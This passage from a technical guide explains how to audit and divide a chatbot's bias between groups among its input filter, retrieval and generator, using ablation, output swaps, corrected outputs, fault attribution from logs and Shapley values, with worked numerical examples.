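Switching off the input filter in a test environment shows how much of the gap between groups depends on the filter. If the gap disappears, the filter was necessary for it. If the gap stays, the later components can produce it without the filter, although the filter may still block one group's messages more often.

The effect of removing retrieval is harder to interpret, because a generator without documents may guess, give a vaguer answer or refuse. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) compared language models before and after adding retrieval, on more than 13 types of bias, and found that retrieval generally reduced bias. Earlier research cited by Zhao and colleagues found that even a small amount of biased information can significantly affect the answers, and that retrieval may amplify the bias. Both results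 can be right, since the effect depends on the documents, the questions and the generator. By testing a chatbot with and without retrieval, a builder can learn whether removing retrieval would shrink the gap, but not whether the retriever serves one group worse than another.

Refusals can make a chatbot look less biased, so the auditor should also count how many messages it answers with the component on and with it off.

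An auditor cannot switch off the generator, because nothing else writes the reply. The auditor can replace it with another model, but the new model has biases of its own.

### Swapping outputs within a pair

Swapping keeps every component running and changes only what one of them returned. In the birth certificate example, the auditor takes the pages that the search found for the woman with a husband, substitutes them for those found for the woman with a wife, and reruns the generator and the output filter. If the reply to the woman with a wife improves, the difference in the pages was enough to cause at least part of the gap for that pair. The auditor should also make the opposite swap, because worse pages might not harm one woman's reply even if better pages improve the other's.

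A swap gives the generator the same pages for both couples, but those pages may not be correct for both. If the generator answers the female couple from the pages retrieved for a husband and wife, its reply may be complete but give the wrong rules. Someone therefore has to check the new reply against the couple's actual needs. A swap also cannot reveal the fault in the earlier example, where the search returned the same inadequate pages for both women.

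Random variation can make a replacement look successful. *CausalFlow* (2026), a method for tracing failures in AI agents, replaces one step, keeps the earlier ones and reruns the later ones. It tries several replacements and holds the step responsible if at least one turns the failure into a success. This standard is lenient for a chatbot whose replies vary between runs. If rerunning it unchanged produced a better reply 10% of the time, five reruns would produce at least one 41% of the time.

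The remedy is a placebo. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, rerun each failed task five times with a corrected action and five times with the agent's original action. The effect is the difference between the success rates:

effect = (success rate with the replacement) − (success rate with the original output)

Suppose the woman with a wife gets a helpful reply in 6 of 20 runs with her own pages and in 16 of 20 with the other woman's. Swapping the pages raises her chance of a helpful reply from 30% to 80%, an increase of 50 percentage points.

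A placebo also helps with a problem that Shah describes. Rerunning a step gives every later step another chance to turn out differently, so an early step with no influence can appear to matter. The later steps get the same extra chance in the placebo runs, so subtracting the placebo result removes its effect.

Before replacing a component, the auditor has to check that an unchanged rerun behaves like the live chatbot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test system, making five copies of each. When the copies used the same random seed, they agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they differed from the original run in 9 cases when the system's tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator, and all the differences disappeared once the researchers saved and restored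 it.

Comparing restored copies only with each other would therefore have hidden the error. A chatbot has more state that can go missing, such as the version of the search index or a stored memory of the user. If the model runs on another company's servers, the auditor may be unable to reproduce individual replies and should compare rates over many runs instead.

### Substituting a correct output

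Replacing a component's output with a correct one shows what a perfect repair of that component would achieve. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues developed this method in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), using a system that captions photographs. One component listed the objects and activities in the picture, a language model wrote possible captions from the list, and a reranker chose the best.

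Online workers first rated the captions for 1,000 images and found 57.8% of them satisfactory. The workers then corrected the output of one component at a time. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, ran the remaining components and had workers rate the new captions. Correcting the detector improved the system by 18%, correcting the language model by 3% and correcting the reranker by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) later measured how individual steps in preparing data for a classifier affect fairness rather than quality, and found that many of the steps introduced bias.

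For a group gap, the auditor makes the corrections for both groups and measures how far the gap shrinks. Earlier tests already supply much of what this requires, because the filter test labels which messages should pass and the retrieval test lists the pages the search should return. This method finds the fault that swapping misses. If both women get full answers once they are given the pages they need, the gap came from the search, even though the search returned the same results for both.

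The method does not work on the last component, because replacing the final reply with a correct one closes any gap by definition. The generator's contribution is therefore the gap that remains when all its inputs are correct and no output filter interferes.

A correction can also make the result worse. In one image that Nushi and colleagues describe, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Removing the word corrected the list, but the language model then assigned too low a probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and described a person instead.

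Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, measured how often this happens in another setting. Language models proposed repairs to a damaged database by choosing rows and a change to make to them. The researchers knew the correct rows and the correct change, so they could run each proposal as it stood, with either part corrected, and with both corrected. Correcting only the change made 17 of 108 proposals worse. In all 17, the model had selected rows that were not damaged, and its milder change had limited the harm.

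A chatbot's components can compensate for each other in the same way. When retrieval returns the wrong pages, a generator that gives vague answers does little damage, but a better one might confidently explain the wrong rules. So if correcting one component gives a poor result, that component may still be at fault, and the auditor should also try correcting two at once.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmless messages about each of two groups through a chatbot with an input filter, a search and a generator. A reply can be helpful only if the search found relevant documents. The percentages are shares of the messages that reached each stage:

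| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed the filter | 980 (98%) | 920 (92%) |
| Got relevant documents | 882 (90%) | 782 (85%) |
| Got a helpful reply | 838 (95%) | 743 (95%) |

The share of messages that get a helpful reply is the product of the three rates:

helpful = (filter pass rate) × (retrieval rate) × (generation rate)

This is 83.8% for group A and 74.3% for group B, a gap of 9.5 percentage points. The auditor can now give group B one of group A's rates at a time:

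| Change for group B | Helpful replies | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | |
| Group A's filter rate | 79.1% | 4.8 |
| Group A's retrieval rate | 78.7% | 4.4 |
| Group A's generation rate | 74.3% | 0 |
| Group A's filter and retrieval rates | 83.8% | 9.5 |

The filter and the search each account for about half of the gap, and the generator accounts for none of it. The two separate gains add up to 9.2 points rather than 9.5 because each repair helps slightly more once the other is in place. A builder who looked only at the drop at each stage might have started with the search, because it fails on 15% of group B's messages while the filter blocks only 8%. But the search also fails on 10% of group A's messages, so less of that loss contributes to the gap.

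### Later rates describe only the messages that got through

The calculation assumes that the messages the filter blocked would have done as well as the ones it passed. But group B's retrieval rate of 85% comes from only the 920 messages that reached the search. Raising the filter's pass rate to 98% would let through another 60, which may, for example, name the group more explicitly or use rarer words.

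The repair would gain about 2.9 points instead of 4.8 if the search found relevant documents for only half of those 60, and 5.7 points if it found them for all 60.

The equal generation rates may be misleading for the same reason. Suppose the filter blocks most messages that contain the word "lesbian", and the generator also answers those messages badly. The generator's 95% for group B would come mainly from messages without the word. Once the builder repaired the filter, the generator's rates would show a gap that was not in the table. To check, the auditor sends the blocked messages through the later stages with the filter off and recalculates the rates for all 1,000 messages.

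*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) shows how separating the stages can change the explanation. In its simulation, copies of GPT-4o-mini assessed patients, assigned hospital beds and audited the decisions. The patients came in pairs with the same medical need but a different nationality, religion or similar attribute. Outcomes differed in 70 of 1,152 pairs. The auditing model caught 81.6% of these cases when it could review everything, but only 56.2% when limited to one review per round.

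Arslan had expected a busy auditor to make worse judgments. The two rates behind the result point elsewhere:

| | Cases reviewed | Bias caught in reviewed cases | Bias caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited reviews | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| One review per round | 65.6% | 85.7% | 56.2% |

The auditor's judgment on the cases it reviewed was about the same, and the whole decline came from cases it never reached. The overloaded auditor would seem to be doing well from the middle column alone. The small rise from 81.6% to 85.7% is probably chance, since there were so few pairs.

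### Dividing the bias of a task-oriented chatbot

The 2023 study by Su and colleagues is the most direct attempt to divide a chatbot's bias among its components. It includes the earlier example of the search for a female psychiatrist. Their systems had a database-call model, a database and a response model.

The researchers began by rewriting existing conversations. A program searched each turn for words on a list of terms for gender, age or race, and noted which other groups each word could be changed to. It picked one word and one new group at random, such as "mom" and "male". A trained rewriting model then rewrote every turn to match. The program made the same change in the recorded database calls and search results to keep the conversation consistent. Because the choice was random, they rewrote each dataset three times and averaged the results.

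They measured the quality of a response with BLEU, a score for how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. The reference was the reply in the dataset, or its rewritten version for a rewritten message. Their measure of bias is the relative change in BLEU:

F = |BLEU(original) − BLEU(rewritten)| / BLEU(original)

If the score is 0.20 for the original messages and 0.16 for the rewritten ones, F is 0.20. An F of zero means that the responses to both sets matched their references equally well.

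The attribution then takes three steps. The values come from the paper's illustration and are made up:

| Step | Setup for the rewritten message | F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system runs as it is | 0.23 |
| 2 | The database contains entries that match the rewritten message | 0.18 |
| 3 | The system also uses a rewritten copy of the original message's database call | 0.14 |

The fall from 0.23 to 0.18 comes from searches that failed because the database had no matching entry. Su and colleagues do not count this as bias. In this illustration, the database-call model accounts for the further fall of 0.04, and the response model accounts for the remaining 0.14, or 78% of the 0.18 that counts as bias.

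The real experiments used three language models, GPT-2, BART and T5, trained on two datasets. Google SGD has more than 20,000 conversations between a person and a virtual assistant, and Taskmaster-2 has 17,289 spoken conversations between two people. The researchers trained each system end to end, so one network learned to write both the database calls and the responses. The shares therefore belong to two tasks rather than two separate models, and retraining the network to improve one task could change the other.

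### What the results support

Su and colleagues write in their abstract that a system's bias usually comes from the response model. Most of their results on Google SGD fit that claim, but on Taskmaster-2 the database-call model contributed more. Two datasets with opposite results don't justify "usually". The paper's conclusion that the biased component varies with the dataset is more accurate.

One possible reason is that the database calls were much less accurate on Taskmaster-2. The models identified everything the user wanted in 59% to 62% of cases, compared with 79% to 82% on Google SGD. A component that makes more mistakes has more opportunities to make them unequally. The study did not test this explanation.

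Bias was lowest for gender and highest for race. BART was usually the least biased model, and T5 performed better than GPT-2 but was more biased. Training the models on other conversation datasets first did not noticeably increase bias, although the researchers had expected it to.

On Taskmaster-2, a few of the database-call model's shares were negative because the bias score rose when the researchers replaced its calls. If F went from 0.18 to 0.20, for example, the database-call model would get −0.02 and the response model 0.20. In such cases, Su and colleagues found biased calls that had not affected the response. When they supplied matching calls, the responses became biased. A builder who repaired only the database calls could therefore increase the bias, much as some corrections made captions and database repairs worse. Some small negative values could also be due to chance.

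In another example, the fault is in a fixed list of cuisines rather than in either model. The rewriting changed a request for "American food" to "Hispanic food", and the system searched for Mexican restaurants. The database call has to choose from the list, and "Mexican" was the only cuisine on it related to "Hispanic". The method assigns any resulting bias to the database-call model, but to help someone who wanted Peruvian food, the builder would have to add cuisines to the list rather than retrain that model. The two requests are also for different kinds of food, so different results are not in themselves a bias.

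### Limits of the score and the method

BLEU measures resemblance to one reference reply, so a correct answer that is worded differently scores badly. BLEU can also be too lenient. When a user asked whether a place would suit children, the system answered, "Yes, I can book a ticket for you." When the question said "adults" instead of "children", the system gave the same answer and added that the user would soon be visiting a historical landmark. Su and colleagues treat the added sentence as a sign of bias, but neither response answered the question.

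The rewritten references are another source of error. If the rewriting model produces an awkward sentence, a good response will match it less well, and the lower score will look like bias in the chatbot. The systems' BLEU scores were also low, between 0.16 and 0.24, which magnifies small changes. A drop of 0.04 gives an F of 0.25 if the original score is 0.16 and 0.17 if it is 0.24.

Because F uses an absolute value, it doesn't show which version got the worse response, and it can give a component the wrong share of the bias. Suppose BLEU is 0.20 for the original messages and 0.24 for the rewritten ones, so F is 0.20. After the researchers replace the database calls, the rewritten score falls to 0.18 and F to 0.10. By this method, the calls account for half of the bias, even though replacing them removed the rewritten version's entire 0.04 advantage and left it 0.02 below the original.

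Without the absolute value, ordinary sensitivity to wording would also tend to cancel out, because it favours each version about equally often. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance. They recommend comparing every group swap with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text. Su and colleagues did not report such a comparison, so some of the bias they measured may be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

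Any such noise is mostly counted in the response model's share, because that share is whatever remains after the other steps. Errors in the rewritten references are counted there too. This could help explain why the response model looked worse on Google SGD, but it would not explain the opposite result on Taskmaster-2.

The third step swaps within a pair, so it makes the database calls match but doesn't correct errors in them. In the psychiatrist example, the call for the original message left out the word "female", and its counterpart for the male version would have no gender either. Both calls would then search for any psychiatrist in Fremont. The database-call model would no longer add to the score, even though the user who asked for a woman could still get a man.

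Finally, the method cannot find bias in the database. The researchers did not have the databases behind the two datasets, so they built a lookup table from the recorded results and changed its entries to match the rewritten messages. That was reasonable for testing the two language models, but it assumes that the database serves every group equally well. A real directory may list far fewer female psychiatrists than male ones. An auditor with access to the real database should keep the searches that return no results and work out whether the records, the categories or the query caused each failure.

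### Fault attribution from execution traces

Su and colleagues' method requires someone to construct replacement outputs. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, describe a less demanding method that uses only logs. They designed it to find which part of a system is most sensitive to poor input, such as a foggy photograph, and did not test it on chatbots or social groups.

The tester writes rules for how each component's output should behave when the input changes in ways that should not matter. For example, adding fog to a picture should not make an object detector report new objects. Software engineers call these rules metamorphic relations, and the tester can use them without knowing the correct output. Oliveira and colleagues applied the same idea to demographic descriptions when they compared search results and sentiment labels.

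SETA runs the system on the original input and the altered one, and logs both runs. A component fails if it breaks any of its rules, and the system fails if any component does. The score for component i is

FC_i = (system failures in which component i broke a rule) / (all system failures)

Dividing each score by the total for all components gives its share of the blame:

α_i = FC_i / (FC_1 + FC_2 + … + FC_m)

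Suppose a system fails 100 times. The detector breaks a rule in 80 of those failures and a classifier in 40, sometimes both in the same failure. Their scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so their shares of the total are two thirds and one third. Chowdhury and D'Souza count all the failures rather than blame the first component to break a rule, because an earlier component may have made a subtle error that no rule covered.

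The main test of the method used a camera system for railway maintenance vehicles, with one object detector and five classifiers for things like signals and speed signs. Under fog, the published scores are 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for a signal classifier. By the formula, the scores should add up to 1, but these add up to 0.85, and those under impulse noise add up to only 0.10. The published figures therefore cannot be the shares the formula defines, and the test gives little evidence about how well the method divides blame.

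Chowdhury and D'Souza say that the scores are correlations. A component that breaks a rule because it received bad input gets blamed along with the one that supplied the input.

### Adapting SETA to gaps between groups

An auditor could replace the fog with a change of group, but several other parts of the method would have to change as well.

For an input filter, it is sensible to require the same verdict for both messages, as long as both are harmless. The search, however, should return a page about two mothers for one couple and not for the other. A better rule for the search is that each couple gets the pages it needs, which means that a person has to write down which pages those are.

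SETA's way of counting skipped components would also mislead an auditor. It adds a fault to any component that ran for only one of the two inputs. That makes sense if a missing classifier is a sign of trouble, but in a chatbot, a blocked message never reaches the search or the generator. If the filter blocks one message in each of 100 pairs and nothing else goes wrong, the filter gets 100 faults for its verdicts, and the search and the generator get at least 100 each for not running. The filter then gets at most a third of the faults, although it caused every failure. The auditor should score a component only on pairs in which both messages reached it.

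SETA also counts a system failure whenever any component breaks a rule, even if the final output is fine. To explain a gap between groups, the auditor should count only the pairs in which one message got a helpful reply and the other did not. Otherwise, the auditor could attribute most of the gap to a search component whose results often change without affecting the answers.

The score should also show which group the faults affect. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the search misses a needed page only for group B in 120 pairs and only for group A in 80. SETA's method would count 200 faults, but group B has only 40 more than group A, a difference of four percentage points. The auditor should report both figures, and run paraphrases of the same messages to see how many of the 200 faults would occur without any change of group.

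Even with these changes, the scores would only rank the components that might be responsible. But they require no new runs, because the auditor can compute them from those already logged to measure the gap. The auditor can then reserve swaps and corrected outputs for the components with the highest scores, and for any component that could be failing both groups in the same way.

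## When the components' shares do not add up

An auditor who replaces components one at a time can measure each one's share of the gap, but the shares may not add up to the whole. In an example worked through below, the gap is 12 percentage points. Repairing only the filter removes 4 points, repairing only the search removes 4 and repairing only the generator removes 5, for a total of 13. All of these measurements can be correct, because the mismatch comes from interaction, the part of a gap that depends on two or more components together.

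### How a filter can hide a biased generator

In an earlier example, a filter blocked messages containing the word "lesbian" that the generator would also have answered badly. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmless messages about each of two groups, A and B, and the filter blocks the 100 messages about group B that contain the word. The generator would refuse 80 of those 100 if it received them. All the other messages get helpful replies.

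| Repair | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| Generator only | 10 points |
| Filter only | 8 points |
| Both | 0 |

Replacing one component at a time attributes 2 points of the gap to the filter and none to the generator, which leaves 8 points unexplained. This effect is usually called masking. A builder who relied on these figures would repair the filter and leave the generator alone, and most of the gap would remain.

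Masking can also be partial. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe two similar job candidates who have the same chance p of getting a job but different chances of promotion afterwards. Across all applicants, the difference in promotion is only p times as large as it is among the people who get the job. The same holds for a filter that passes an equal share p of both groups' messages:

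gap in the whole chatbot = p × (gap among messages that pass the filter)

If a strict filter passes 20% of each group's messages about a subject, a 30-point gap in the generator becomes a 6-point gap in the chatbot. Loosening the filter until it passes 90% would widen the chatbot's gap to 27 points, even though the generator has not changed.

Dwork and colleagues argue that the right figure depends on how much time passes between steps. A new employee who hopes for promotion years later cares about the promotion chances of people already in the company. When one step immediately follows another, the final outcome may be all that matters. A chatbot's stages take seconds, so the gap in the final replies better measures what users experience. A builder who plans to loosen a filter, however, needs both figures.

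### Biases that cancel

Two biases in opposite directions can leave no gap between groups. If the filter blocks five more of every 100 messages from group B, and the generator refuses five more of every 100 from group A, both groups get the same share of helpful replies. Repairing only one component opens a gap of about five points.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives a hiring example with 90 majority applicants, 10 minority applicants, 20 interviews and two jobs. Minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview, but only a third as likely to get a job once interviewed, so every applicant has a 2% chance of a job overall. If the employer removed only the interview preference, minority applicants would have a third of the majority's chance of a job.

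*Fair Preprocessing* describes a case like this in software that predicted whether people were good credit risks. Before making predictions, the software reduced the data in two steps. PCA condensed the variables into a few new ones, and SelectKBest kept the variables most closely related to the outcome. With both steps, the software rated women good risks 0.5 percentage points more often than men. Without them, it rated women good risks 11.7 points less often than men. The two steps offset a bias against women from elsewhere in the system.

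To measure the effect of a single stage, the researchers used a removal test:

1. Build a second copy of the system without the stage.
2. Train both copies on the same data and run them on the same people.
3. In each group, count the people who get a favourable prediction only with the stage, subtract those who get one only without it, and divide by the size of the group.
4. Subtract one group's result from the other's.

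People whose prediction stays the same drop out of the calculation, so the score equals the gap with the stage minus the gap without it.

SelectKBest turned favourable predictions into unfavourable ones for 3.6% of the men and 1.1% of the women. That 2.5-point difference is much smaller than the 12.2-point change from removing both steps, even though PCA alone did not cause the change. The steps may interact, or SelectKBest may also have turned some unfavourable predictions into favourable ones, which these percentages leave out. The figures are also imprecise because the study's test sets for this data held 300 people, so 3.6% of the men was at most about ten.

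The researchers applied the test to 69 stages in 37 systems. When they could not remove a stage, they compared it with a reference version, as an auditor must do with a chatbot's generator. The results depended on the rest of the system. For example, the same scaling step favoured one group in a system with one type of classifier and the other group in a system with another, although the two systems also differed in other steps.

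They suggest using such differences deliberately, by following a biased step with one biased in the opposite direction. Reverse-biased embedders work the same way. But repairing either component later brings the gap back.

### Fair components in an unfair chatbot

Under certain conditions, a chatbot will treat groups equally if each of its components does, as Bower and colleagues prove. Among messages that deserve an answer, the share that get a helpful reply is the product of the rates at each stage, as in the previous section's example of 2,000 messages. The ratio of group B's overall rate to group A's is therefore the product of the ratios at each stage, and it is 1 if every stage's ratio is 1. In that example, group B's rates at the filter, the search and the generator were 0.94, 0.94 and 1 times group A's, so its overall rate was 0.89 times group A's. Unlike shares in percentage points,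 these ratios do not depend on the order in which the components are repaired.

The proof requires the rates at every stage to describe the same messages, those that ultimately deserve an answer. Bower and colleagues give the example of someone who would be good at a job but never learned to write a good résumé. Rejecting this person is correct by the interview stage's own standard, so an audit of that stage would find no error. Similarly, a filter's policy might allow it to block all sexual vocabulary. An audit against that policy would not count a blocked question about lesbian sexual health as a false alarm, even though the user gets no answer. The auditor should therefore test every stage with the same set of harmless, answerable messages.

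Even then, equal average rates are not enough. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, give a counterexample about college applications that also works for a chatbot with an input filter and an output filter. Each filter, tested alone, passes 75% of both groups' harmless messages. Every message from group B has a 75% chance of passing each filter. Half of group A's messages always pass, and the other half have a 50% chance. If the two filters make their errors independently, these are the shares that pass both:

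group A: (1² + 0.5²) / 2 = 62.5%

group B: 0.75² = 56.25%

Two filters with no gap have produced a chatbot with a gap of 6.25 points. The proof is one line. For any set of probabilities p,

average of p² = (average of p)² + variance of p

The averages are equal, so the gap is the difference between the variances, which are 0.0625 for group A and zero for group B.

This is consistent with the proof about ratios, because the second filter receives only the messages that pass the first. Of those, it passes 83% of group A's and 75% of group B's. The result also depends on the filters being independent. If both made exactly the same mistakes, the second would block nothing more and the gap would disappear.

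In the college version, a student needs only one acceptance from two applications, and 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B get at least one. Dwork and Ilvento treat that gap as something of a technicality, because the chances of individual students move closer together. Requiring a message to pass two filters instead widens the differences between individual messages, so that chances of 50% and 75% of passing each filter become chances of 25% and 56% of passing both.

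A similar problem can arise within a search that combines two scores. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, imagine a website that ranks books by multiplying the chance of a click by the expected rating:

| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of a click** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Expected rating** | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
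| **Product** | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Either score alone would rank one of the two books by non-white authors first and the other last, but multiplying the scores puts both at the bottom. A chatbot's search could push pages about one group to the bottom in the same way if it multiplied each page's similarity score by a weight for the type of page.

These examples prove that fair components can form an unfair system, but not that they often do. Wang and colleagues also tested several datasets, including one from a large working recommender system. Repairing any one component did not make the system fair, but repairing each one separately was highly effective. Dwork and Ilvento are more cautious, concluding that tests of individual components cannot safely establish whether a system is fair, since biased components can also combine into a fair system.

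### Dividing the gap among three components

When components interact, the auditor can measure the gap with every combination of repairs. Take a chatbot with a filter (F), a retrieval stage (R) and a generator (G). To simulate the repairs, the auditor substitutes correct outputs for the filter and the search, and swaps in a generator that showed no gap when tested alone. These are invented results:

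| Components left unrepaired | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| F, R and G | 12 |
| F and R | 7 |
| F and G | 8 |
| R and G | 8 |
| F | 6 |
| R | 3 |
| G | 2 |
| None | 0 |

Repairing the filter first lowers the gap from 12 points to 8, so the filter's share is 4 points. Repairing the search next lowers the gap to 2, so the search's share is 6, and repairing the generator removes the last 2. If the builder instead repairs the generator first, then the filter, then the search, the generator's share is 5 points, the filter's is 4 and the search's is 3. The search's share is half what it was in the first order, although its faults are the same.

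There are six possible orders:

| Order of repair | F | R | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, R, G | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| F, G, R | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| R, F, G | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| R, G, F | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| G, F, R | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| G, R, F | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| **Average** | **5** | **3.5** | **3.5** |

The averages in the last row are the components' Shapley values, and they add up to 12. Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The general formula for component i is

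φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of components, S is a set of components that does not include i, |S| is the size of that set, and v(S) is the gap when only the components in S are left unrepaired. The sum covers every S, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of all n! repair orders in which the builder repairs i when the other unrepaired components are exactly those in S. *Compositional RL* (2026) derives the same weights for teams of language models by adding models, rather than repairing components, one at a time.

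For the filter, the formula gives

φ_F = (1/3)(6 − 0) + (1/6)(7 − 3) + (1/6)(8 − 2) + (1/3)(12 − 8) = 5

The eight gaps also reveal which components interact. For two components, the interaction is the gap with both faulty minus the gaps with each faulty alone:

- F and R: 7 − 6 − 3 = −2
- F and G: 8 − 6 − 2 = 0
- R and G: 8 − 3 − 2 = 3

The filter and the search overlap, perhaps because the filter blocks some messages for which the search would have failed anyway. The search and the generator make each other worse, possibly because the generator guesses when pages are missing and guesses less well for group B. There is no additional three-way interaction. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally between the two components involved, so the search gets its own 3 points, minus 1 for its overlap with the filter, plus 1.5 for its interaction with the generator, for a total of 3.5.

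*Compositional RL* lists four conditions, and only the Shapley value satisfies all of them. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the result gets nothing, and the shares of two combined problems are the sums of the separate shares. These are reasonable rules for dividing credit, but splitting a joint effect equally is still a convention. If missing pages cause harm only when the generator guesses badly, no measurement can determine how much of that harm is due to the search.

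Shares can also be negative. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) divides the gap between men and women in an income prediction among the variables in census data. A variable with a negative share narrows the gap. In the chatbot whose two biases cancel, the filter's share is 5 and the generator's is −5. A negative share is therefore not necessarily an error. Some of the negative shares that Su and colleagues found for database calls came from biases that offset each other.

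### Choosing the first repair

The Shapley value is a component's average contribution over every order in which the builder might make the repairs, so the component with the largest share is not necessarily the best one to repair first. In the example, the filter has the largest share, but repairing the generator first leaves the smallest gap, 7 points compared with 8 for the filter.

If the builder can repair two components, the best pair is the filter and the search, which leaves a gap of 2 points. Repairing the filter and the generator leaves 3, and repairing the search and the generator leaves 6. A builder who always made the most useful next repair would start with the generator and miss the best pair. The table of eight gaps shows all of this, so the auditor should report it along with the averages. The builder also has to consider how difficult each repair is, since writing a missing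 page may take an afternoon, while retraining a generator may be impossible.

Evidence that this happens in real systems is less clear. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an AI agent, including tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, for their effect on correct answers. Liu argues that choosing parts one at a time would miss the best combination on a set of mathematics problems, because adding any one part to tool use lowers the score. The paper's results contradict this, since adding reflection to tool use raises the score from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 0.43, the best score.

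### The number of runs

With n components, the auditor has to measure 2ⁿ gaps, one for each combination of repairs, so three components need 8. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, needed 16 settings to divide an AI agent's success among four modules. With 1,000 matched pairs, each gap takes 2,000 runs, so the three-component chatbot needs 16,000. A chatbot with nine modules, like BlenderBot 3, would need more than a million.

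The auditor can reduce the work by reusing stored outputs. If repairing the input filter lets through 60 more messages, the auditor only has to run the later stages on those 60. The auditor can also treat several related components as one, or estimate the averages from a random sample of orders.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues recommend the equal surplus value, a rule that takes about ten measurements for nine components instead of 512. Each component gets the gap it produces alone plus an equal share of the remainder. In the example, the separate gaps add up to 11, so each component gets a third of the remaining point, and the shares are 6.3, 3.3 and 2.3. But the rule ignores which components interact, so the generator's share is a third smaller than its Shapley share.

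Each gap must also be measured on enough messages. If every gap is accurate to within two points and the errors are independent, the difference between the filter's share and the search's is also accurate only to within about two points, so shares measured as 5 and 3.5 could actually be equal.

Small samples can also create apparent interactions. In one of Liu's tests, on questions that required looking up facts, an agent with only tool use scored 0.284. Adding structured reasoning lowered this to 0.217, and adding reflection instead lowered it to 0.212. Adding both gave 0.271, which is 0.126 higher than if the two losses had simply added up. When Liu averaged the scores over ten runs, that surplus shrank to 0.045.

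### Combining repairs

Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022), in *Cascaded Debiasing*, tested whether several repairs work better than one. They used software that takes tables of data and makes yes-or-no predictions about matters such as income and credit risk. Two of their nine repairs changed the training data, four changed the training method and three changed the finished predictions. They tried each repair alone and 50 combinations of repairs on four datasets, and scored the results on nine measures of fairness.

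Two repairs usually did better than one, but single repairs did better in 44% of comparisons. Three repairs did worse than two as often as they did better. On accuracy and a related measure, three did worse than two in six of eight comparisons (75%). There were only eight because the researchers compared averages for each measure and dataset.

The choice of repairs mattered as well as the number. One set of three repairs appeared among the ten best results more often than any other set, while a set that differed only in its last repair appeared most often among the ten worst.

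Some repairs narrowed a gap by making the software less accurate. On American census data, 13 of the single and combined repairs narrowed the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates. A false negative here is a person with a high income whom the software predicted to have a low one. Ten of the 13 repairs raised the false-negative rate for at least one group, and the other three lowered it for both. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe how a repair can narrow a gap while making results worse. If income improves everyone's chance of acceptance but helps men more, giving it less weight narrows the gap and lowers acceptance for both men and women.

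None of this software was a chatbot, and Ghai and colleagues used every repair with its default settings, so a chatbot builder cannot assume the same percentages. The builder still has the same reason to test repairs together instead of adding up their separate effects.

### Testing again after a repair

After any repair, the builder should measure the whole chatbot again. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) recommend looking for the cause, changing it and re-evaluating the system until the result is satisfactory, with further tests after release. They also note that researchers have neglected interactions between stages, so a builder will find little published guidance on them.

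The retest should repeat the original matched pairs to check whether the repair fixed the known fault. It should also include new pairs, since a builder may have added an exception for the exact phrases in the first test, and the repair may not work on other messages.

The results should include each group's rate as well as the gap. If a repair lowers the share of messages that get helpful replies from 84% to 70% for group A and from 72% to 70% for group B, it closes the gap but gives both groups worse service.

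The builder should also send harmful messages through the whole chatbot and compare the miss rates for each group. A harmful message gets a harmful reply only if the input filter misses it, the generator complies and the output filter misses the reply. These are invented rates, and those for the later stages cover only what reaches them:

| Change | Input filter misses | Generator complies | Output filter misses | Harmful replies |
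|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Looser input filter | 35% | 10% | 30% | 1.05% |
| Less cautious generator | 20% | 40% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Both | 35% | 40% | 30% | 4.2% |

The looser filter alone adds 0.45 percentage points and the less cautious generator alone adds 1.8. Together they add 3.6 points, more than the 2.25 points from summing their separate effects. A builder who tested and approved each change separately would underestimate the combined harm.

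The auditor can use the gaps measured earlier to predict the effect of a repair, then check the prediction with a retest. In the three-component example, repairing the generator should lower the gap from 12 points to 7. If the gap is still 10 points on retest, the actual repair may be weaker than the simulated one, or another component may have changed in the meantime.

An investigation also needs to finish before the system changes. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of racial discrimination at Upstart, an American lender, that began under a legal agreement in 2020. The investigators found a less discriminatory version of Upstart's lending model, but by then the company had already updated the original. A chatbot builder can avoid much of this delay by keeping the matched pairs and harmful messages as a test and running it whenever a component changes, including when a supplier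 updates the generator.
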